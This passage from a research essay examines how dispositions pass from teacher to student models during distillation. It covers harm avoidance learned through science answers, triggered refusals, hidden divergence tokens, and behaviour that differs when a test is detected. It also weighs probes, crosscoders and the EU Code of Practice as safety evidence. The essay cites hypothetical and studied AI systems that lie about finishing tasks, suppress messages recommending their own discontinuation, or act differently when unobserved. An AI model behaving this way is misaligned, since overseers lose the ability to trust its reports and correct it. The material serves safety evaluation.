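where $\eta$ is the step size. To find out whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two changes together:

$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step left its outputs on this input unchanged, to a first approximation.

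This concerns weights, but a further line connects it to behaviour. Suppose the teacher took its step to lower some loss $L_T$, for instance one that rewards praise of owls. Then $\delta = -\eta_T \nabla L_T$, and the student's own value of that loss changes by about

$$\nabla L_T^\top \Delta = -\frac{1}{\eta_T}\,\delta^\top\Delta \le 0$$

So the student gets no worse at praising owls, and usually gets better, even if its only training inputs were requests for numbers.

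A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this happens. Its liking for owls is $2a + b$, and the number it outputs is $a - 3b$. The teacher and student both start with their weights at 0. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to $(0.2, 0.1)$, which raises its liking for owls to 0.5 and changes its number to $-0.1$. The student then takes one training step of size 0.1 towards the teacher's number, which moves its weights to $(-0.01, 0.03)$ and raises its liking for owls to 0.01. The student's liking rises because it is built the same way as the teacher, whose number fell when its liking for owls rose.

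If the student's number were instead $a + 3b$, the same training would move its weights to $(-0.01, -0.03)$, and its liking for owls would fall to $-0.05$. In a real network, the effect of each weight depends on the values of the others, so a student that starts from different weights may respond quite differently to the same numbers.

Li and colleagues studied a cleaner version of the experiment, which Cloud and colleagues had introduced. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits and has extra outputs that this training ignores. The student learns only to copy the extra outputs, on inputs of random noise. The student still classifies digits much better than chance, although it never trained on a digit. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this happened only when the two networks started with the same weights.

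The theorem leaves out much of ordinary distillation. It covers one small training step, but distillation takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point, the difference in its outputs becomes clearer, but long training may recover a smaller share of the change. When the student learns from sampled text, its step has the right direction only on average, and filtering the text can alter that average. The theorem also assumes that the trait came from a change in the teacher's weights. In many of the experiments with numbers, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in being given an extra instruction, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. It also doesn't cover models with different starting weights.

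A student that moves towards its teacher may also acquire a slightly different trait. Zhao and Zhong (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026) gave teachers favourite colours, cities and animals and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student. One teacher loved emerald, and its student's probability of naming green rose by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those it came from the same group as the favourite, such as colours of a similar hue. A developer who looked only for the teacher's exact disposition might miss the one its student acquired.

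### Divergence tokens

If the numbers don't mention owls, something else about them must carry the preference. Simon Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a small set of divergence tokens carries it. These are the tokens at which teachers with different preferences would continue differently. After "654, 823," for example, a teacher that prefers owls might be most likely to write a 5 and one that prefers cats a 2, while at most other positions they would agree. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the effect by leaving these tokens out of the student's training.

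Simpler statistics can also carry a preference. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number. They took an unbiased model's answers and replaced every number with one drawn at random at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. In Pythia, a family of small language models, this scrambled data passed on 40 to 92% of the preference. In four OLMo models of about a billion parameters, it passed on only 5 to 36%.

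Researchers can identify the teacher's instruction from its data even when a student trained on that data doesn't acquire the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that made a base model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In theory, the teacher's real prompt gives the lowest expected loss, and any other prompt raises it by the KL divergence between the outputs under the two prompts. Their search was approximate, but 18 of its 20 results named the animal the teacher had been told to prefer. The search also succeeded on datasets from which students had not acquired the preference under the usual training, and changing how those students trained could bring it out. So if one student fails to acquire a trait, another might still acquire it from the same data.

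Logits can reveal more than text does. Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation from a teacher with a favourite animal, using continuations of ordinary text that they screened for mentions of the animal. Words related to the animal still appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. Removing the names of animals from the loss greatly reduced transfer but did not end it. A developer who inspects only the training text would find neither signal.

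### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer through numbers between models with different origins. Blank and colleagues found none when they trained a Qwen student on an OLMo teacher's numbers. After training, the student named cats 1.2% of the time, dogs 5.2% and tigers 2.6%, all less often than before.

Tang and colleagues searched more sensitively by training thousands of students with different settings and counting those whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student. Because they used Pythia models, they could vary the initial weights and the order of the training data separately.

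| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
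| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the 14% in the last row is well above chance, so a shared origin isn't necessary. But the preference was far stronger when the student and teacher began as the same model. In Pythia, sharing initial weights helped more than sharing the order of the data, but in OLMo, sharing training data helped slightly more than sharing initial weights.

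A developer can't predict how much of a teacher's bias will pass to its student from a measurement of the teacher's bias alone. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it. When they moved the statement from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased, but its student acquired much less of the preference. Some versions of a model also worked well as teachers but badly as students, or the reverse.

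Dispositions seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which the teacher answered everyday requests and a filter removed answers that hinted at its preference. Students from other families still acquired the preference. But people and AI models that later read the filtered answers could often identify it, so part of the transfer may be ordinary learning from hints the filter missed.

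### Harm avoidance learned from science questions

The experiment most relevant to the argument from matching tests involves a disposition that matters for safety, which is how far a model will go to avoid harming people. Tang and Yen (*Imprinting*, October 2026) altered this disposition in Qwen3-32B. They had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write 22 short scenarios that ended in a decision, each with a harmful and a harmless continuation. They then trained one copy of the model towards the harmful continuations and another towards the harmless ones.

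Both copies then took five standard tests. Three measured knowledge, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and two measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Neither copy differed significantly from the original on any of them. This doesn't establish that they were equivalent, but no measured difference exceeded 2.3 percentage points.

The differences were much larger on a sixth test, ManagerBench, in which the model acts as an agent that must choose between pursuing its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The original avoided the harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3% and the harm-accepting copy in 24.9%. A developer who had run only the first five tests might have concluded that the harm-accepting copy was as safe as the original.

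Tang and Yen next had the original teacher and its two altered copies answer the same questions in science, mathematics and related subjects. They kept only correct answers, and only questions that every version of the teacher could answer. The resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They used each teacher's answers to train students from other model families or generations: Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and Granite-4.1-8B. They also tried on-policy distillation with two of these students.

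The table gives the percentage of ManagerBench cases in which each of those two students avoided the harm. The gap is the difference between the percentages for the harm-avoiding teacher's student and the harm-accepting teacher's student.

| Student and method | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher's answers | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
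| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher's answers | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy | 35.5% | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy | 39.5% | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 points |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, and their students reproduced most of that difference after training only on the teachers' correct answers to academic questions. Ministral-8B showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became more reluctant to pursue their objective when only property was at risk, so their caution was a shift in how they weighed objectives against damage and not purely a greater concern for people.

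The results were weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The Ministral-8B students, from the same company, still fell in the expected order, but with smaller differences. The Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher was more cautious than the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher, but the student of the original teacher didn't consistently fall between them. The Granite students hardly differed. Tang and Yen didn't find out why the results were weaker. It may be relevant that each set of teachers clearly affected the student from its own company, although Granite also learned a good deal from the Qwen teachers.

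The students' rates of compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent relation to which teacher they had. The altered teachers didn't differ clearly from each other in refusal, so the students had no difference to acquire, and the result doesn't show that refusal passes on less than harm avoidance does. Comparing the students with their own teacher is more informative. On HarmBench, one of the two tests of refusal, the original teacher complied with 4.5% of harmful requests, its Qwen student with 21.0%, and its Granite student with 9.0%. So students that came fairly close to the teacher in harm avoidance could still comply with harmful requests much more often.

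Divergence tokens, where the other altered teacher would have chosen a different token, explain part of the transfer. They made up about 2% of the tokens in the teachers' answers and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left them out of the training, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens had no such effect. Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the gap, perhaps because well over half of the divergence tokens still marked a difference between the teachers.

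Later safety training reduced the difference without eliminating it. Tang and Yen trained some of the students to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Harm avoidance rose to 52.1% in the Qwen student of the original teacher, but only to 39.3% in the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher. The Granite students reached 72.5% and 65.5%, respectively. After this training, all four students complied with harmful requests less often, so a developer who looked only at refusals might have thought the training had solved the problem.

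Tang and Yen created these dispositions deliberately and measured them mainly on one benchmark. A disposition that developed during normal training might be more or less likely to pass to the student. But the student in this experiment became more willing to risk harming people, and a developer who distills a model for its scientific ability has no obvious reason to test for that.

The on-policy results are consistent with those of Askin and colleagues, who studied teachers and students with the same starting weights. In their experiments, misalignment passed to the student more strongly through on-policy distillation than through sampled text. When they kept the teacher fixed and varied the prompts on which it supervised the student, the prompts affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined where the misalignment was strongest. If a teacher had become misaligned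 while giving advice, for example, its student was also most misaligned when giving advice. Choosing harmless prompts is therefore an unreliable way to stop a bad disposition from passing on.

### A triggered refusal and knowledge of a test

Harm avoidance seems to have affected the teachers' choice of words even in answers about science. A disposition that appears only in rare situations may have no such effect. In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues compared the two kinds of disposition. They trained some teachers to refuse in response to a secret trigger and others on material from a benchmark. They then distilled both groups through sampled text and through logits, using either lists of numbers or answers to general questions.

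The table gives averages for four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. GPQA and ARC-Challenge are tests of scientific knowledge. The refusal figures are for the trigger that passed best from teacher to student, a combination of common words.

| Result | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, general answers | Logits, numbers | Logits, general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, correct | 26.3% | 29.4% | 31.1% | 28.2% | 31.1% |
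| ARC-Challenge, correct | 72.7% | 75.1% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Refusals of triggered prompts | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 57.5% |

On average, students gained benchmark knowledge by every route, though the gains were small and a few students got slightly worse. Students would have made some of these gains with any teacher. In a control experiment, the smallest Qwen student improved by 2.0 points on GPQA after training on numbers from a teacher that had never studied the benchmark, compared with 3.5 points when the teacher had. That difference is three questions out of 198. The ARC-Challenge results are more convincing, because the same student scored between 3.5 and 8.9 points higher with a teacher that had studied the benchmark than with one that hadn't. Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

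The difference in refusals is much too large for that. Students that learned from text refused triggered prompts about as rarely as before distillation, while those that learned from logits on general prompts refused more than half of them. The logit-trained students refused less often on average with the other triggers, which were unusual strings that everyday prompts rarely contain, and their average across all four triggers was 31%.

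The theorem about shared starting points suggests why, since it guarantees movement towards the teacher only if the teacher's outputs on the training inputs have changed. A triggered refusal leaves the teacher's answers to other prompts almost unchanged. Suppose the teacher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of refusing a prompt that contains just one of the trigger's words. If it answered 3,000 such prompts, the chance of at least one refusal in the text would be 26%. A student that learns from logits receives the slightly raised probability of refusal on every prompt.

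Students the same size as the teacher acquired the refusal more often than smaller students did (69% versus 19% for Qwen, and 85.5% versus 56.5% for Gemma). The same-size students were probably also copies of the model from which Mansurov and colleagues made the teacher, so either the size or the shared starting point could explain the difference.

The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. Some students also learned to refuse, but none ever reproduced that sentence exactly. A test that searched for it would have given a transfer rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts.

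### Common origin as evidence

Two models have a common origin if they started from the same weights, if one learned from the other's outputs, or both. A common origin is evidence about their dispositions that doesn't depend on their test scores. Suppose investigators discover that a teacher already in use is unusually willing to risk harming people, and nobody has tested its student for this. The developer could learn very little about whether the student has the same fault from months of matching scores in mathematics and coding. The student's training on the teacher's answers is a much better reason to suspect that it does.

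This evidence extends beyond the kinds of prompt that the developer sampled, unlike the $3/n$ limit on disagreements, but its strength depends on how closely the models are related. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, 97% of Pythia students that began as the same model as their teacher acquired more of its preference than any control, but only 14% did when one model was a Pythia and the other an OLMo. Similarly, a suppressed skill came back fastest in a student whose starting weights already contained it. The evidence probably also weakens over a long line of students. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through repeated rounds of distillation and found that they decayed or held steady, except in a few runs where the trait grew stronger and the model's writing got worse.

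Common origin is a reason to expect two models to share dispositions, whether good or bad. A developer who therefore expects the student to have the teacher's caution should also expect it to have the teacher's undiscovered faults. But common origin doesn't show that the two models have a disposition to the same degree. Students of the original Qwen teacher avoided harm about as often as the teacher did, but they complied with more harmful requests.

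Common origin is weakest as evidence that a student shares its teacher's rare, conditional behaviours, which are also the hardest to test for. A student trained on text sampled from its teacher will probably not acquire a precaution or fault that doesn't affect the teacher's answers to the distillation prompts. Those prompts often resemble test questions, so if the teacher behaves differently during tests, the student may learn only from examples of its test behaviour.

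In the earlier calculation, the developer started with a 1% probability that the student differs from its teacher only when there are no signs of a test, and 10,000 matching tests raised it to 1.1%. A common origin could lower that probability. If such a difference were half as likely between related models, the probability would fall to about 0.55%, which more tests of the same kind could not achieve. But the halving is plausible only if the teacher behaves the same way whether or not there are signs of a test. If the teacher makes an exception when there are no such signs, the exception resembles a triggered refusal, which Mansurov and colleagues' student models hardly ever learned from text.

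## Evidence that would support a claim of shared dispositions

A common origin makes a student more likely to share its teacher's dispositions, but it doesn't show how strong they are in the student. A developer can learn more by testing how both models respond when the situation changes, comparing how they work internally, and keeping detailed records of how the student was made. A European code of practice already lets companies assess a model less thoroughly if it is similar to another, and it requires less evidence than these methods would provide.

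### Changing the incentive

In an invented example, a developer tests how often a teacher and its student lie about whether they have finished a coding task. Both lie in 2% of runs. The developer then changes one line of the prompt, so that admitting failure will lead the user to cancel the project. The teacher now lies in 5% of runs and the student in 40%.

The teacher and student lie at the same rate at the first level of incentive but at different rates at the second. Fifty runs per model at the higher level are enough to show the difference, since the developer should expect two or three lies from the teacher and about 20 from the student. Even a million runs at the lower level would not have revealed it.

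The stronger incentive multiplies the odds of lying (the probability of lying divided by the probability of not lying) by 2.6 for the teacher and by 33 for the student. If another increase of the same size multiplied the odds by the same amounts, the teacher would lie in 12% of runs and the student in 96%. This extrapolation could easily be wrong, since either model's rate of lying might level off or jump.

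If the curves instead matched at every level, within a margin chosen in advance, that would support the argument's second premise much better than a single matching rate. Voudouris and colleagues also say that evaluators should define the levels before testing and independently of how the models perform. If "strong incentive" is defined as whatever makes the teacher lie, the scale may be meaningless for the student.

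### Varying many features

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, apply this approach on a large scale. Working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they put 23 language models into 11 simulated environments that gave each model a chance to act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of these situations independently, including whether the model's goal conflicted with people's goals and whether anyone would review its actions. They then fitted

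$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

where $p$ is the probability of the unwanted action, $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, $c_i$ gives the effect of that setting, and $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment. A developer could fit this equation separately to a teacher and its student. If the two share a response function, both the baseline and the effects should match, apart from sampling error.

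Comparing how changes in a situation affect each model's behavior can separate explanations that a single rate can't. If both models almost never interfere with attempts to shut them down, one may have little tendency to preserve itself, while the other may leave alone any process that people have set up. They could then behave differently when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest varying whether interference would change the outcome, because only a model trying to preserve itself should respond to that difference.

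The most consistent trend in their results was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, although this varied a good deal from model to model. A student less capable than its teacher might therefore respond less to such conflicts. That would probably make it safer in this respect, but the teacher's curve would still predict the student's poorly.

The method can miss behaviour that depends on a combination of features. The 12 features can be combined in about 7.4 million ways, but the 600,000 runs come to roughly 2,400 for each model in each environment. The equation can be fitted to so few runs because it assumes that each feature has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the others are. A student might lie only when its goal conflicts with the user's, nobody will review its work and the date is after a certain year. That would violate the assumption, and random combinations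 might rarely include all three conditions. The second premise remains uncertain for such combinations and for any feature that nobody thought to vary.

How a developer finds test situations can also bias the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unwanted behaviour in their first environments, so they had to change the environments until some appeared. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 scenarios in which the teacher and the student each misbehave 2% of the time, runs the teacher once on each, and keeps the 20 or so in which it misbehaved. If the student then runs once on those 20, it will probably misbehave in none of them and look far safer than its teacher. The developer can avoid this mistake by running the teacher again on the same 20 and comparing the student with that second run. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced a similar bias by testing their changes on randomly chosen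 models and combinations of features.

### Measuring propensities on a common scale

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measure propensities on scales that run from about $-3$ to $+3$. The four they tested were preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being extraverted, and answering questions without knowing the answer. For each, they used about 250 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough that wrong answers would reflect a model's inclinations more than its ability.

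Each question tolerates a certain range of the propensity. If a model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to a mistake. If the blue pot holds \$200, a model can prefer red quite strongly and still choose correctly. With $b_l$ and $b_u$ for the ends of the range and $\theta$ for the model's level, the probability of a correct answer is

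$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the linear classifiers, $a$ sets how sharply performance falls outside the range, and $A$ is chosen so that a model in the middle of the range always succeeds. At either end it succeeds about half the time. GPT-4.1 estimated the range for each question from written guidelines, and the researchers then found the $\theta$ that best fitted each model's answers.

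Twelve models were measured without a system prompt and then with seven different ones, which ranged from strongly encouraging a trait to strongly encouraging its opposite. Two of these models resemble the invented teacher and student. Without a system prompt, Nemo and Qwen 3-4B-I were both slightly introverted, at $-0.14$ and $-0.13$. But Qwen's level of introversion followed the prompts closely (a correlation of 0.94), while Nemo's hardly did (0.12). On risk, they also started close together ($-0.05$ and 0.11), but both followed the prompts closely (0.99 for Nemo and 0.92 for Qwen). So two models can respond to prompts similarly on one trait and differently on another.

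These correlations summarize the curves by measuring how regularly a model follows the prompts, so a model whose behavior changes a little at every step can score as high as one whose behavior changes a lot. The prompts also tell the model how to behave rather than giving it an incentive. A student might obey an instruction to be cautious exactly as its teacher does and still give in much sooner when a user pleads with it.

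Three of the twelve models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues didn't measure R1 itself. The three students scored $-0.22$, 0.15 and 0.64 on the tendency to answer without knowing, so at least one must differ from R1 by 0.43 or more, whatever R1's score. Their scores for risk aversion were closer together, at 0.85, 0.95 and 1.10. However, Llama 3.3, which was not distilled from R1, scored 0.78, so this similarity may have little to do with R1.

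These scales support the second premise only if they help predict behaviour on new tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using six existing benchmarks that weren't designed to measure propensities. Some classifiers used only the abilities each question required, while others also used the range of propensities it tolerated. Adding propensities improved predictions on benchmarks left out of the training for ten of the twelve models. The average gain was small, at 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding them didn't significantly improve predictions on new questions from benchmarks used in training. This is some evidence that propensities matter for unfamiliar tasks, but it doesn't directly test whether two models with matching curves will continue to match on other tasks.

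*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a generic set of propensities to replace scales invented separately for each problem. Such a set would suit comparisons between a teacher and a student because a developer couldn't choose only the scales on which the two agree.

### Comparing internals

Matching curves support the behavioural reading of a shared disposition, but the causal reading also requires evidence from inside the models. One way to get it is to train a probe on the teacher and apply it to the student. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. If the two models' activations differ in size or arrangement, the developer first has to fit a map from the student's activations to the teacher's, using ordinary text unrelated to the probe.

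The result is most informative when compared with that of a second probe trained directly on the student. If both probes work on the student, the two models probably represent the concept in corresponding ways. If only the second probe works, the student represents the concept differently. If neither works, the student may lack the concept or encode it in a way that a weighted sum can't recover. In Nielsen and colleagues' bird classifiers, for example, even a new linear rule recovered very little of the hidden attribute from the students trained with KL divergence.

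A working probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The developer can check this by shifting both models' activations along the probe's direction by increasing amounts and recording how often each model lies or refuses. This gives another pair of response curves, with an internal property varied instead of the prompt. If the curves match, that supports the third premise on the causal reading, at the level of description that the probe captures.

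Probes can only look for concepts that the developer has already chosen. Model diffing is the attempt to list the differences between two models without choosing them in advance, and a crosscoder is one tool for doing so. It takes the activations $h_T$ and $h_S$ of the teacher and the student on the same text and describes both with a single list of feature strengths $z_i$, most of them zero. Each feature has one vector for the teacher and another for the student:

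$$\hat{h}_T = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^T, \qquad \hat{h}_S = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^S$$

Training makes these reconstructions accurate while penalizing $\lambda \sum_i z_i\big(\|d_i^T\| + \|d_i^S\|\big)$, which keeps the number of active features small. If a feature's vector is long for the teacher and near zero for the student, the feature may represent something that only the teacher represents. A person then reads the texts on which the feature is active and tries to work out what it stands for.

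The penalty can produce false differences. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its true vector in one model has length $s$. Ignoring all other features, training sets the learned length $d$ to minimize $(s-d)^2 + \lambda d$, which gives $d = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a vector of length 1 in the teacher shrinks to 0.8, and one of length 0.15 in the student shrinks to 0. The crosscoder would then list the feature as missing from the student, although the student has a weak version of it. The crosscoder can also represent one shared concept as two separate features, one for each model, which makes the concept look like two differences.

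A crosscoder can also miss real differences. The list won't include a feature that is never active on the texts the developer uses, so this method can miss a rare trigger as easily as ordinary tests can. An empty list of differences is therefore weak evidence for the second premise. A confirmed difference is more useful because the developer can use it to decide what to test next.

### Records of how the student was made

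Much of the evidence about common origin is usable only if someone recorded the training. A useful record would include the exact version of the teacher, the student's starting weights, the prompts, the distillation method, any filtering of the answers, and any later changes to the student.

The training record should show what data the student was trained on, which weights it started from, and which version of the teacher was used, because each affects what a developer should expect. Training on text sampled from the teacher rarely passes on behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and a student can keep a suppressed skill from its starting weights. The teacher's safety evidence may concern a later version than the one that generated the data. If several teachers supervised the student, the record should also show which teacher handled which prompts.

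The topics of the distillation data are less informative than they might seem. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the academic answers would have given an auditor no obvious reason for concern, but a description of the teacher would have given a clear one.

Records can also be incomplete or wrong, particularly when training data from the internet includes text written by unknown models. Hu and colleagues' search for the teacher's instruction suggests that investigators can sometimes check a record against the data. But even a perfect record mainly changes how likely the second premise was before testing, so it doesn't replace measuring the finished student.

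### The European criteria

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, has the clearest rules for applying safety evidence from one model to another. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", such as the risk that a model enables a biological attack or that people lose control of it.

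The comparison begins with a "safe reference model", for which *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions. The model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards, which is presumed if the company developed the model itself. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

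A second model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular systemic risk if it meets all of these criteria:

1. After identifying the risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the second model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
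3. There are no known differences in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially greater.

The company must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information when it applies the second and third criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do all the work it skipped.

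The status lightens four duties:

| Duty | Usual requirement | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Independent outside evaluators test the model, if the company can find qualified ones | Not required for that risk |
| Monitoring after release | Outside evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
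| Report to the AI Office | An update every six months for the company's most capable models | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The company must still give the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. The report must describe, at a high level, the model's training method and data and how they differ from those of the company's other models. This gives regulators some of what a good provenance record contains, but not necessarily the student's starting weights or the teacher's exact version.

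In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organization SaferAI, uses Anthropic's models to explain the purpose of the exemptions. In Campos's example, if the company shows that its large model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it will have very little left to do for those two. The exemptions in the chapter are narrower than this suggests, because none of them excuses a company from running its own evaluations. But the chapter also lets companies avoid repeating assessments that are still appropriate, and how much work that saves depends on interpretation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office may issue guidance on such concepts and will review the code at least every two years.

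METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on similarly safe or safer models in its template for companies' safety frameworks. Outsiders may have trouble finding out how often companies rely on the rule, since companies don't have to publish a summary for a model with this status.

### Do the criteria support the inference?

The code requires the company to show only that the second model isn't materially more dangerous than the first. This is a weaker conclusion than shared dispositions, which the argument from matching tests is meant to establish. A student can therefore qualify if it is safer than its teacher or differs from it in harmless ways.

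This makes the case for the rule fairly strong when harm requires skill. Suppose a teacher attempts a difficult cyberattack in 1% of cases where it has the opportunity, and succeeds in half of its attempts. Its student makes the attempt in 4% of such cases but succeeds in only 5% of its attempts. The teacher causes harm in 0.5% of cases and the student in 0.2%, even though the student attempts the attack four times as often. The rule also saves time that experts would have spent on a small model and can instead spend on the most dangerous one. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations.

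Lower capability protects much less when the harmful act is easy. Almost any model that can use a computer can delete a file or ignore a warning that someone might get hurt. If the student in the example succeeds as often as its teacher, it causes four times as much harm. The status applies to one risk at a time, so a company could reasonably claim it for biological weapons but not for loss of control, where propensities matter more.

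The benchmark criterion fits the first kind of harm much better than the second. A lower score on a virology test suggests a safer model, while on a refusal test it suggests a less safe one. The reference to minor gains in capability indicates that the drafters had ability tests in mind. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which would cover more of what a student might fail to inherit, though it notes that safety benchmarks are still in development.

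That leaves mostly the third criterion to cover propensities, and it is about *known* differences. A company that ran HarmBench on Tang and Yen's models would know that the students complied with more harmful requests than their original teacher, while one that ran only tests of knowledge and coding would not. The required safety margin should discourage companies from treating ignorance as evidence of similarity, but the chapter doesn't specify how large the margin must be. The exemption from outside evaluation also excludes some of the people most likely to discover a difference. In effect, the company can assume much of the second premise where nobody has looked for evidence against it.

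The reference model may not have a full assessment either. A company could compare a small model from 2026 with a large one that it released before July 2025 and for which it never completed the chapter's assessment. Long public use without serious incidents is some evidence that the older model is safe. But if its safety depends on a disposition to refuse, that record is weak evidence about a newer model that may not share that disposition.

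The code handles the discovery of faults better. As an example of a reason to update one model's report, it gives a serious incident involving a "similar model", which includes the reference model. This agrees with the evidence on common origin. The criteria should also prevent some careless comparisons between models released in different ways. If only the student's weights are public, anyone can train away its safeguards, and the company should count that as a difference in affordances. The intervention reading then matters, and the company would need to retrain copies of both models on the same harmful data to see whether their safeguards fail equally fast.

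Companies could collect much better evidence about propensities without repeating the full assessment. In the invented example, a second incentive level and 50 runs per model were enough to distinguish a student that lies 40% of the time from a teacher that lies 5% of the time. Making a similar comparison for each propensity relevant to a risk would give companies some known similarities to use when applying the third criterion.
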